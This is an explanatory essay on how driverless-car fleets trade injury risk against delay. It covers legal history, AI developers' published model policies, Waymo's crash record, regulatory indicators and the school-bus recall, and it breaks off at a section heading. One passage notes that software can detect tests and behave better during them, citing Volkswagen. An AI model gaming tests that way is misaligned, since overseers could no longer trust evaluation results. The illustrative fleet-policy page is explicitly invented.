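In 1970 Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could rupture it. A 1977 article by Mark Dowie in the magazine *Mother Jones* made a Ford memo famous. According to the usual story, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto for $11 a car.

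The memo, written in 1973 by the Ford engineers E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, was about something else. NHTSA was considering a rule on fuel leaks, and Ford prepared the analysis to argue against the part that dealt with cars rolling over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks a year from the whole American industry, not the Pinto in particular, and it did not deal with rear-end crashes. It compared costs and benefits for society, using NHTSA's own estimate of about $200,000 for a death:

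| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.5 million |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor who reexamined the case in 1991, noted that the jury in the best-known Pinto trial never saw this memo. In 1978, that jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned at 13 as a passenger in a Pinto. The judge reduced the sum to $3.5 million. But the jury did have evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness and that inexpensive parts would have made the tank safer, and the appeal court condemned the company for balancing lives against profits.

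The General Motors case fits the popular story better. In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, wrote a short analysis of deaths in fires fed by leaking fuel. He assumed up to 500 such deaths a year in GM vehicles, valued each at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM vehicles on the road, which gave about $2.40 per vehicle. He also wrote that a human life was beyond value.

Twenty years later, on Christmas Eve 1993, a speeding driver hit the back of Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu in Los Angeles. The car caught fire and severely burned Anderson, her four children and a friend. At the trial in 1999, their lawyers compared Ivey's $2.40 with an estimate of $8.59 a car for a safer design. GM replied that Ivey had written the memo on his own and that it had played no part in the design. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages.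 The judge cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled.

Some companies responded by choosing their words more carefully. When NHTSA fined GM $35 million in 2014 over faulty ignition switches, the agency published GM training slides from 2008 that listed words for staff to avoid in reports, including "defect" and "safety". GM suggested "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

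### Do jurors punish the calculation itself?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this fear in an experiment published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2000. Almost 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a carmaker whose faulty electrical design caused four fatal fires a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $4 million for each death prevented. The victims' families had already received compensation, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

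Different groups read different versions. In one, the company had done no formal analysis. In the others, it had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives and decided against the change. In some of these, the company valued each life at the $800,000 that courts were awarding, and in others at NHTSA's figure of $3 million.

| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
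| No cost-benefit analysis | About $1 million |
| Analysis with $800,000 a life | About $3.5 million |
| Analysis with $3 million a life | About $10 million |

The company that put the highest value on life, and came closest to paying for the repair, received the largest penalty. Viscusi thought the larger number had acted as an anchor, because a jury that wants to punish a company for writing "$3 million" will look for a bigger sum. The result is hard to dismiss because the crash was the same in every version, but real juries might behave differently, since the participants did not deliberate or hear a defence lawyer explain the analysis.

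In a 2015 article prompted by the ignition-switch scandal, Viscusi argued that hostile courts had discouraged carmakers from thinking systematically about risk. He proposed that companies use the government's much higher values for preventing a death, and that the law protect those that do. A fleet operator could use the government's values to derive an exchange rate between injury and delay. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.7 million for 2024, and it counts a serious injury at 10.5% of that, or about $1.44 million. If an hour of travel time is worth $20, a serious injury is equivalent to about 72,000 hours of delay, or 260 million seconds. The injury penalties in the earlier example of turning across traffic were far smaller.

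### Why silence may be worse

The opposing view is that secrecy increases liability, because jurors and regulators punish concealment more than they punish a hard decision. Cruise, for example, permanently lost its driverless permit after an October 2023 crash in San Francisco that another driver caused. The California State Assembly paper recounts that the state's DMV acted after claims that Cruise had stopped its video of the crash before the part where its car dragged the pedestrian. The company might have survived if it had reported the whole event.

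In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive, over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla withheld crash data, which their expert later recovered from the car. It is unclear how much this influenced the jurors, and Tesla contested the verdict. Hiding the robotaxi crash narratives probably also hurt Tesla, on a smaller scale, because it let people assume the worst about crashes that were often somebody else's fault.

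American courts deciding negligence cases also consider whether a precaution was worth its cost. A company that never compared the benefit with the cost has less to say in its own defence. Many fleet operators can no longer avoid writing their tradeoffs down. If a planner's configuration file gives an injury a penalty of 50 million and a second of delay a penalty of 1, the company has already done a cost-benefit analysis, and the car repeats it many times a minute. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand the file and its history, and if nobody recorded the reasons for the penalties, the jury will see the numbers without an explanation.

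Both views are probably right about different documents. Viscusi's results suggest that a dollar figure for a life is dangerous in any company's files, and the Cruise case suggests that misleading a regulator is more dangerous. An operator can reduce both risks by using an official value, explaining it to the regulator before anyone is hurt, and showing what it did to reduce harm. A less welcome way to avoid the problem is to adopt a single neural network with no readable weights. It would be hard to detect that a company had done this partly for legal reasons.

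### What AI developers publish about their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of large AI models, have published their choices in more detail than any robotaxi operator. Like a robotaxi operator, each company sets one policy for many agents, because a very large number of copies of its models run at once, answering questions, writing code or negotiating by email. The comparison below uses the documents that set out these choices, OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026.

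| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count? | Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, then its other instructions, then those of the business using the model, then the user's | Anthropic, businesses and users all count, usually with more trust in that order |
| What protects third parties? | Mainly limits on harm that no business or user can override | A few absolute prohibitions, and a duty to weigh harm to others against the benefit of helping |
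| What about many copies making the same choice? | No equally direct passage | An explicit warning that copies' choices are highly correlated and that consistent mistakes compound |

OpenAI's approach to third parties resembles a hard limit in a planner. Someone outside the conversation can't give the model orders, but some things remain forbidden even if the user wants them. Anthropic's approach is closer to a weighted cost function with a few hard limits. For example, a model negotiating for a user should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

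Anthropic also asks its model to treat its responses as policies, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This is the same reasoning as multiplying a small risk per trip by the number of trips.

Neither company publishes numerical weights, and a trained model follows its document only approximately. OpenAI has tested its models on sets of difficult prompts, and Anthropic publishes behavioral test results with its major models. Outsiders can run their own tests because the documents are public. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to 12 models from four companies. The models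 diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios. In scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, they broke OpenAI's specification 5 to 13 times as often as in the others. The specification was often ambiguous or contradictory, and the AI models that graded the answers agreed only moderately about which ones complied.

A robotaxi operator could have similar trouble with a document full of phrases like "drive considerately", but distance, speed and waiting time are much easier to measure than honesty.

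### A specimen disclosure

A one-page disclosure could be useful if it stated each rule, how well the fleet followed it, and what had changed. Operators may object that people will exploit the rules, for instance by stepping in front of cars they know will stop, though people learn that by watching the cars. Where an exact figure would cause trouble, an operator could publish a range. A company whose neural network has no explicit weight for each value could estimate the tradeoff between values from the network's choices in simulation and publish that estimate.

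The following page is an illustration. The operator, city and fleet figures are invented, except for the exchange rate, which comes from the official values above.

*Example Cabs in Rivertown: fleet policy, third quarter of 2026. 600 cars, 975,000 trips and 11.7 million miles, 44% of them without a passenger.*

| Subject | Rule or setting | Result this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Never above the posted limit, except to avoid a crash | 37 exceptions, the longest lasting 6 seconds |
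| Schools | At most 12 mph on the nearest 300 metres of road at drop-off and pick-up times | Kept on 99.8% of passes since August 24 |
| Cyclists | Leave at least 1.5 metres or wait behind | Closer on 0.6% of passes |
| Passengers and people outside | Equal weight for equal harm | An outside reviewer checked 1,000 simulated scenes and found 3 exceptions |
| Delay and injury | Accept up to 260 million seconds of delay to prevent one expected serious injury | Unchanged |
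| Uncertainty | Stop and ask remote staff, then clear the lane if safe after 2 minutes without an answer | Lanes blocked for 31 hours in total, 26 minutes at worst |
| Empty cars | At most 5 passes an hour on any residential street, and no waiting outside homes from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Limits broken on 4 streets |
| Places avoided | Freeways and active work zones | 2 cars entered work zones |
| Not published | Source code, sensor design and the full list of weights | The state regulator has the full list |

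*Change log*

| Date | Change | Reason | Expected or actual effect | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | Smallest gap for turning across traffic cut from 5.5 to 5 seconds | Queues behind cars at 14 junctions | Saves 2 seconds per trip on average, and adds about one serious injury every 40 years | Safety board |
| August 24 | School speed cap cut from 15 to 12 mph | Request from the city | Adds 11 seconds per pass | Chief safety officer |
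| September 9 | Clearance from cyclists restored to 1.5 metres | An update on September 3 had reduced it to 1.3 by mistake | 2,100 closer passes in six days, with no collisions | Head of planning |

A reader can check the July change against the company's own rule. Saving 2 seconds on each of 3.9 million trips a year comes to 7.8 million seconds a year, or 312 million over the 40 years in which Example Cabs expects one more serious injury. That exceeds the exchange rate of 260 million seconds per serious injury, so the change is consistent with the rule. A cyclist who thinks 260 million is too low, or that passengers shouldn't save time by putting cyclists at risk, would know which line of the page to challenge.

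## Checking a fleet's conduct from outside

An outsider who doubts an operator's account of its fleet can compare crash rates, study insurance claims, watch the cars from the roadside, or put them through test scenarios on a track or in simulation. These methods measure what the cars do and who gets hurt, and the outsider must then infer the tradeoff behind those results.

| Method | What it can show about who bears the risk | What it misses |
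|---|---|---|
| Crash rates | Whether each group of road users has fewer crashes than with human drivers | Differences within small groups, and which setting caused them |
| Insurance claims | How much harm the operator may have to pay for | Harm that nobody claims for |
| Roadside observation | How fast the cars pass, whom they yield to and how much room they leave | What the car had detected |
| Test scenarios | Whether the car treats a child and an adult differently in the same situation | Situations the tester didn't think of |
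| Simulation | The same, across thousands of scenes | How real people would react |

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes an unusually detailed crash record. Its own staff analyze the data, using methods they have described in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. The table compares their injury crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes regardless of fault.

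| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
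| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The totals come from Waymo's rates per mile and include some crashes outside the listed types. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58).

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20% in the benchmark. The figures are therefore no evidence that Waymo has protected its passengers by shifting risk onto these road users as a group. They also can't be used to tell how Waymo divides risk between its passengers and people in other cars, because each crash counts once, no matter who was hurt.

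There were too few crashes to compare the three groups reliably. The true reduction could be anywhere from 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists. In its previous update, Waymo reported 84% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and the change in each figure since then amounts to about one crash.

### Objections to the benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 690 injury crashes, and Waymo's total would still be 74% lower.

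The percentage reductions also depend heavily on local human drivers and roads. Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reductions are 90% and 71%.

Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. That is a fair reply, but a comparison with average drivers can't show that Waymo meets the competent and careful driver standard.

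Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes by driverless cars in the United States involved an empty one. Among the more serious crashes in the comparison, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied automated car, 14% with an empty one and 66% with a human driver. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates between automated and human-driven cars.

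Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside the car and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag result is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement. As a rough check, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars in Jang's analysis, its total would rise from about 180 to 280, still more than 70% below the benchmark.

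Someone who switches from their own car to a Waymo causes extra driving, because only about 54% of Waymo's miles in California carry a passenger. If that share holds elsewhere, Waymo has about 1.25 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, compared with the benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of two-thirds instead of the 82% calculated with empty miles included.

The record also combines every software release since the service began. An outsider can separate out recent months, because the downloads date each crash, but the counts are then small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove roughly 100 million in the next six months. At the overall rate, that distance would produce about 67 injury crashes but only two or three with pedestrians.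 If a more assertive release had doubled the danger to pedestrians, the count might have gone from three to five, which could easily be chance.

Finally, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The police data also exclude these crashes, so the comparison is consistent. But if a Waymo cuts in front of a cyclist, who swerves into a parked van, the cyclist's injury won't appear in the table.

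### Independent studies and other operators

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the police-reportable crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

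Most crashes that operators report to federal regulators are too minor to report to the police, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes. Jang had an AI model apply a similar rule to the same kind of crashes, and it kept about 27%. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would become about 61%. The conclusion would still hold, but the exact percentage depends on judgement about which crashes to include.

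The San Francisco results are harder to explain because IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in the same city. The IIHS figure was the smallest improvement apart from Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. People in some cities may also report fewer of their minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer.

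IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other operator volunteered its driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Ten crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record, depending on whether the cars had driven 50 million miles or one million.

Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage. If a type of crash makes up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is probably better at avoiding that type than at avoiding crashes in general. Depending on the definitions used, the share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 23% to 46% of the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 19% to 56% of the human share. The method covers every operator that files reports, but it can't show whether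 a fleet is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

In rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each crash involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes suggests that its cars struck the vehicle in front in about 9 and were struck from behind in about 79. The benchmark of 169 splits into roughly 85 of each. Other drivers therefore seem to run into the back of a Waymo almost as often as into anyone else's car, and nearly all the improvement seems to come from Waymo's cars not hitting the vehicle in front. This is only an estimate, because Jang's ratio comes from earlier years and several operators. A reviewer who suspects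 that a fleet brakes too readily should track how often its cars are hit from behind.

The federal reports can mislead reviewers in several ways. Operators tow their own cars after minor damage, so Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common as among human drivers. The difference disappeared when Jang ignored tows of the automated car. Operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the AI model's classification based on the description matched in only 7. A reviewer should check even an unredacted description against the report's other fields.

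### Why deaths are too rare to count

Human driving in the US results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.2 deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would still have about a 4% chance of no deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying that it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result.

The rule of three gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that its rate is below some benchmark. If a fleet would have λ deaths on average over a given distance, the chance of having none is e^(−λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3, so

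miles needed = 3 / benchmark rate per mile

A fleet would have to drive 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer than 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles (3 ÷ (0.2/100,000,000) = 1.5 billion).

The actual American rate is a little higher than 0.2. In 2022, drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians over about 3.2 trillion miles, or 0.235 per 100 million miles.

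| What the fleet has to show | Benchmark per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths of any kind | 1.2 | 250 million |
| Fewer pedestrian deaths than in 2022 | 0.235 | 1.3 billion |
| Fewer than 0.2 pedestrian deaths | 0.2 | 1.5 billion |
| Fewer pedestrian injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark | 34 | 9 million |

At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would take nearly five years to drive 1.5 billion miles. One pedestrian death in that time would raise the required distance to about 2.4 billion miles. A fleet with a true rate of 0.02, a tenth of the benchmark, would still have about a one in four chance of at least one pedestrian death in 1.5 billion miles. The national rates also include freeways and country roads. City streets have more pedestrians per mile, so a local benchmark would probably be higher and the required distance shorter.

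Researchers measure injuries instead of deaths because they can reach a conclusion in weeks rather than years. They assume that a fleet that injures fewer pedestrians also kills fewer, which is likely but not certain. A fleet could avoid many low-speed collisions in car parks and still fail to detect people on dark, fast roads, where a collision is much more likely to kill.

### Insurance claims

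Claims come from injured people and their insurers, so they help check the operator's own crash reports. The largest study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covered about 25 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites the study's finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, so new vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

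Liability claims also more closely reflect the harm a fleet is responsible for, since a driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo usually has no claim against it. But because claims depend on legal fault, they are a poor guide to how risk is distributed. A pedestrian who crossed illegally may never file a claim, even if the planner left them very little room. The published totals also don't separate cyclists from people in cars.

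### Watching from the roadside

A few days of observation can reveal differences in conduct that would take years to appear in crash counts. Suppose observers film a crosswalk and find that 190 of 200 robotaxis yield to a waiting pedestrian, compared with 160 of 200 human drivers. The difference is 15 percentage points, give or take about 6. The observers could repeat the count with children, wheelchair users or people in dark clothing to see whether the fleet treats them differently.

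Passing distances can also help a reviewer estimate the weights. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the truck, a car drives near the cyclist only if its planner weights the passenger's risk more than three times as heavily as the cyclist's. This assumes that the planner minimises weighted risk and that the reviewer's collision estimates are right. Filming passes at several road widths would narrow the estimate.

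Pedestrians may also behave differently around automated cars. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026), people crossed a virtual street away from any junction. In Newcastle, England, high-urgency encounters were more common when all the cars were automated than when all were driven by people, but in Toronto there was no significant difference. If a street has more close calls after robotaxis arrive, the cause may be bolder pedestrians, less careful cars or both, so observers need to record who moved first.

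### Test tracks and simulation

On a track, a tester can create a situation that rarely occurs on the road and change one thing at a time, such as whether the dummy that steps out from behind a parked van is a child or an adult. The tester can also see how fast the car approaches the van before anyone appears. The comparison with a human driver that Waymo made after the Santa Monica crash left out this speed.

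Software that recognises a test can behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions laboratories, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring their exhaust on the road. A regulator should therefore compare test-track results with roadside observations, and test the release the fleet is running.

Simulation covers far more situations, but usually only the operator has the software. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging about deaths, which are too rare to measure from road data. However, crashes between human drivers can't include mistakes that only automated cars make, such as three cars entering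 the same construction closure. An outside reviewer would want to choose the scenes and have the operator run them.

### Harm concentrated on one group

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that reducing total deaths isn't enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He stresses that this is hypothetical, but doubts that anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

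In a less extreme version, closer to a choice a planner could make, passengers face no risk and pedestrian deaths triple to about 22,600. Total deaths still fall by more than 40%, but people who can't afford to ride are in much more danger than before.

Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and rejects any single weighted score because it can let gains for one group outweigh losses for another. Koopman instead proposes minimum requirements, all of which a fleet must meet. They include being no worse than human drivers overall, driving defensively, obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to, and causing no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users. Once a fleet meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

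The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. Based on Waymo's own record, its fleet would have about 4 injury crashes in a week of 6 million miles. If its passengers drove themselves instead, they would have about 12, not counting the miles Waymo's cars drive without passengers. A complete shutdown would therefore add roughly 8 injury crashes a week, assuming that everyone went by car.

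This reply is strong against a demand for perfection but weaker against Koopman's requirements, because an operator can often remove a hot spot without stopping the whole fleet. In the school example, the operator could keep its cars away from crosswalks at school times and retain most of the benefit. If nobody can remove the hot spot, Koopman's rule, applied strictly, would keep human drivers on the road and let 30,000 more people die each year, which is hard to defend morally. Part of Koopman's argument, though, is a prediction that the public would reject such a fleet anyway.

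It also matters whether a group's risk has risen or only its share of a smaller total number of injuries. Suppose children were injured in 9 of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, and in all 7 of Waymo's actual pedestrian crashes. Children would be slightly safer with Waymo, but the pattern would still suggest a fault in how the cars detect or approach them. A rise in a group's risk is a reason to restrict the fleet, while a rise only in its share of injuries is a reason to investigate. Waymo's data show no increase in risk for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, but they don't include separate figures for children, wheelchair users or road workers.

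### The indicators regulators are preparing

Regulators want to notice such patterns before enough people have been hurt to prove them. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research company TRL, concludes that no single crash statistic is sufficient and that regulators need both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as near misses, hard braking and running red lights.

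A common measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has 2 seconds. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such measures to the UN group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. A measure's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

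These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, the threshold would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for each crash it caught. A regulator could still use the total number of alarms, because a sudden rise after a software update would show up within days. It is less certain that the rise would mean more crashes, because the recordings are of human drivers, and an ADS that reacts faster might follow more closely without crashing more often.

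Britain will have to choose among these indicators for the yearly report on its automated fleet. The report must assess how far the fleet's performance is consistent with the safety principles, including the one against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The Department for Transport had received many suggestions for leading and lagging measures but hadn't chosen any when it published its draft in June 2026. The draft also says that comparisons with human drivers should use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. This benchmark is stricter than Waymo's, and the department will also lack mileage data for such drivers.

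To check the principle on groups, the department would need separate near-miss counts for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in vehicles, and the distance driven near each group. The best-scoring measure in the Commission's test, distance to the vehicle ahead, would not register a close pass of a cyclist.

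## Correcting a fleet policy that is wrong

A regulator who spots a sudden rise in close passes still has to get the operator to change its software. With human drivers, the usual tool is a traffic ticket, which punishes one person for one lapse in the hope that they drive better afterwards.

Tickets have had little visible effect on how Waymo parks. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* puts the Bay Area fleet at more than 1,200 cars, so the fines cost roughly $10 per car per week. If officers ticket one illegal stop in a hundred, each illegal stop costs Waymo $1.15 on average, about the price of the paid car park in the earlier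 example about where cars wait.

One stretch of North Point Street, near Pier 39, accounted for 577 of the tickets. Most people would park somewhere else after getting a second ticket there. Waymo could have stopped the whole fleet from parking there with one change to its map. The company says it is working to improve its parking.

Licence points don't work for fleets either. Suppose the average driver gets a ticket for a moving violation every 60,000 miles. A fleet that drove 6 million miles a week and broke the law a tenth as often per mile would still get ten tickets a week. California can suspend a driver who collects four points in a year, so the fleet would lose its licence within days despite driving far better than average.

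The alternatives act on the policy instead of the single incident:

| Tool | Trigger | Speed | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | Days for a remote fix, years if the company resists | A pattern of failures traced to the vehicle or its software | The company usually describes both the fault and the cure |
| Notice of noncompliance (California) | An officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law | Up to three days to reach the state after the company receives it | One officer's observation | No fine and no guaranteed result |
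| Permit restriction | The regulator sees a danger to the public | Six days in the freeway case | Enough to justify the restriction if the company contests it | It stops safe trips along with dangerous ones |
| Fine | A breach of a specific rule | Weeks to years | Proof of each breach | It can become a running cost |
| Civil liability | Somebody suffers an injury or loss | Often several years | A defect or fault, and proof that it caused the harm | Nobody sues over small risks spread across many people |

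### How a US software recall works

NHTSA checks complaints, crash reports and news stories for possible defects. If it sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. It can then move to a more detailed engineering analysis and ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order the recall, and the company can fight the order in court.

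Few cases get that far, because most companies agree to a recall first. Once a company decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to file a report on the problem and the remedy. It must notify the owners, fix every affected vehicle free of charge and report its progress. NHTSA can open a recall query if it later doubts that the remedy worked.

Much of the recall process is a formality for a robotaxi operator. It owns the cars, so it has no customers to notify, and it may have updated the whole fleet before it files the recall report. Regulators often judge an ordinary recall by the percentage of owners who bring their cars in. A remote update reaches every car, but a 100% completion rate doesn't show whether the new software behaves any better.

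### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues a software release that changes how its cars predict what others will do. Most of the fleet gets it in mid-September |
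| September 22 | In the first case Waymo later links to the defect, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| November 20 | Austin's school district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school-run times |
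| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Media reports prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Austin's school district then checked footage from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. A district without such cameras might never have noticed a problem, because none of Austin's bus drivers had reported one, according to the district's assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

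Waymo explained the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including emergency vehicles, public buses and school buses. After the August release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

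In terms of ranked rules, "don't obstruct" took priority over "stay stopped for a school bus". The feature was older and had not caused this problem before. An engineer who improved the prediction software had changed which rule took priority, probably without realising it. Reviewers who checked only the planner's rules would have missed this, because those rules had not changed.

Waymo had finished updating its cars 15 days before its safety board decided on a recall. But on November 5, when the update had only begun to reach the fleet, Waymo had assured the school district, Austin ISD, that software updates were in place. The district's reply letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported five violations since then. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car drove on. The district concluded that the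 updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

The second half of that complaint was stronger than the first. The rollout took until November 17, so some or all of the five cars may not have had the new software yet. Waymo should have told the district which date to count from.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request would have shut down the taxi service for about eight hours a day, and some passengers would have gone by car anyway, with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. A less disruptive option was for Waymo to keep its cars off the streets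 where buses stop, at the times they stop there, until somebody had checked the fix.

### Violations after the recall

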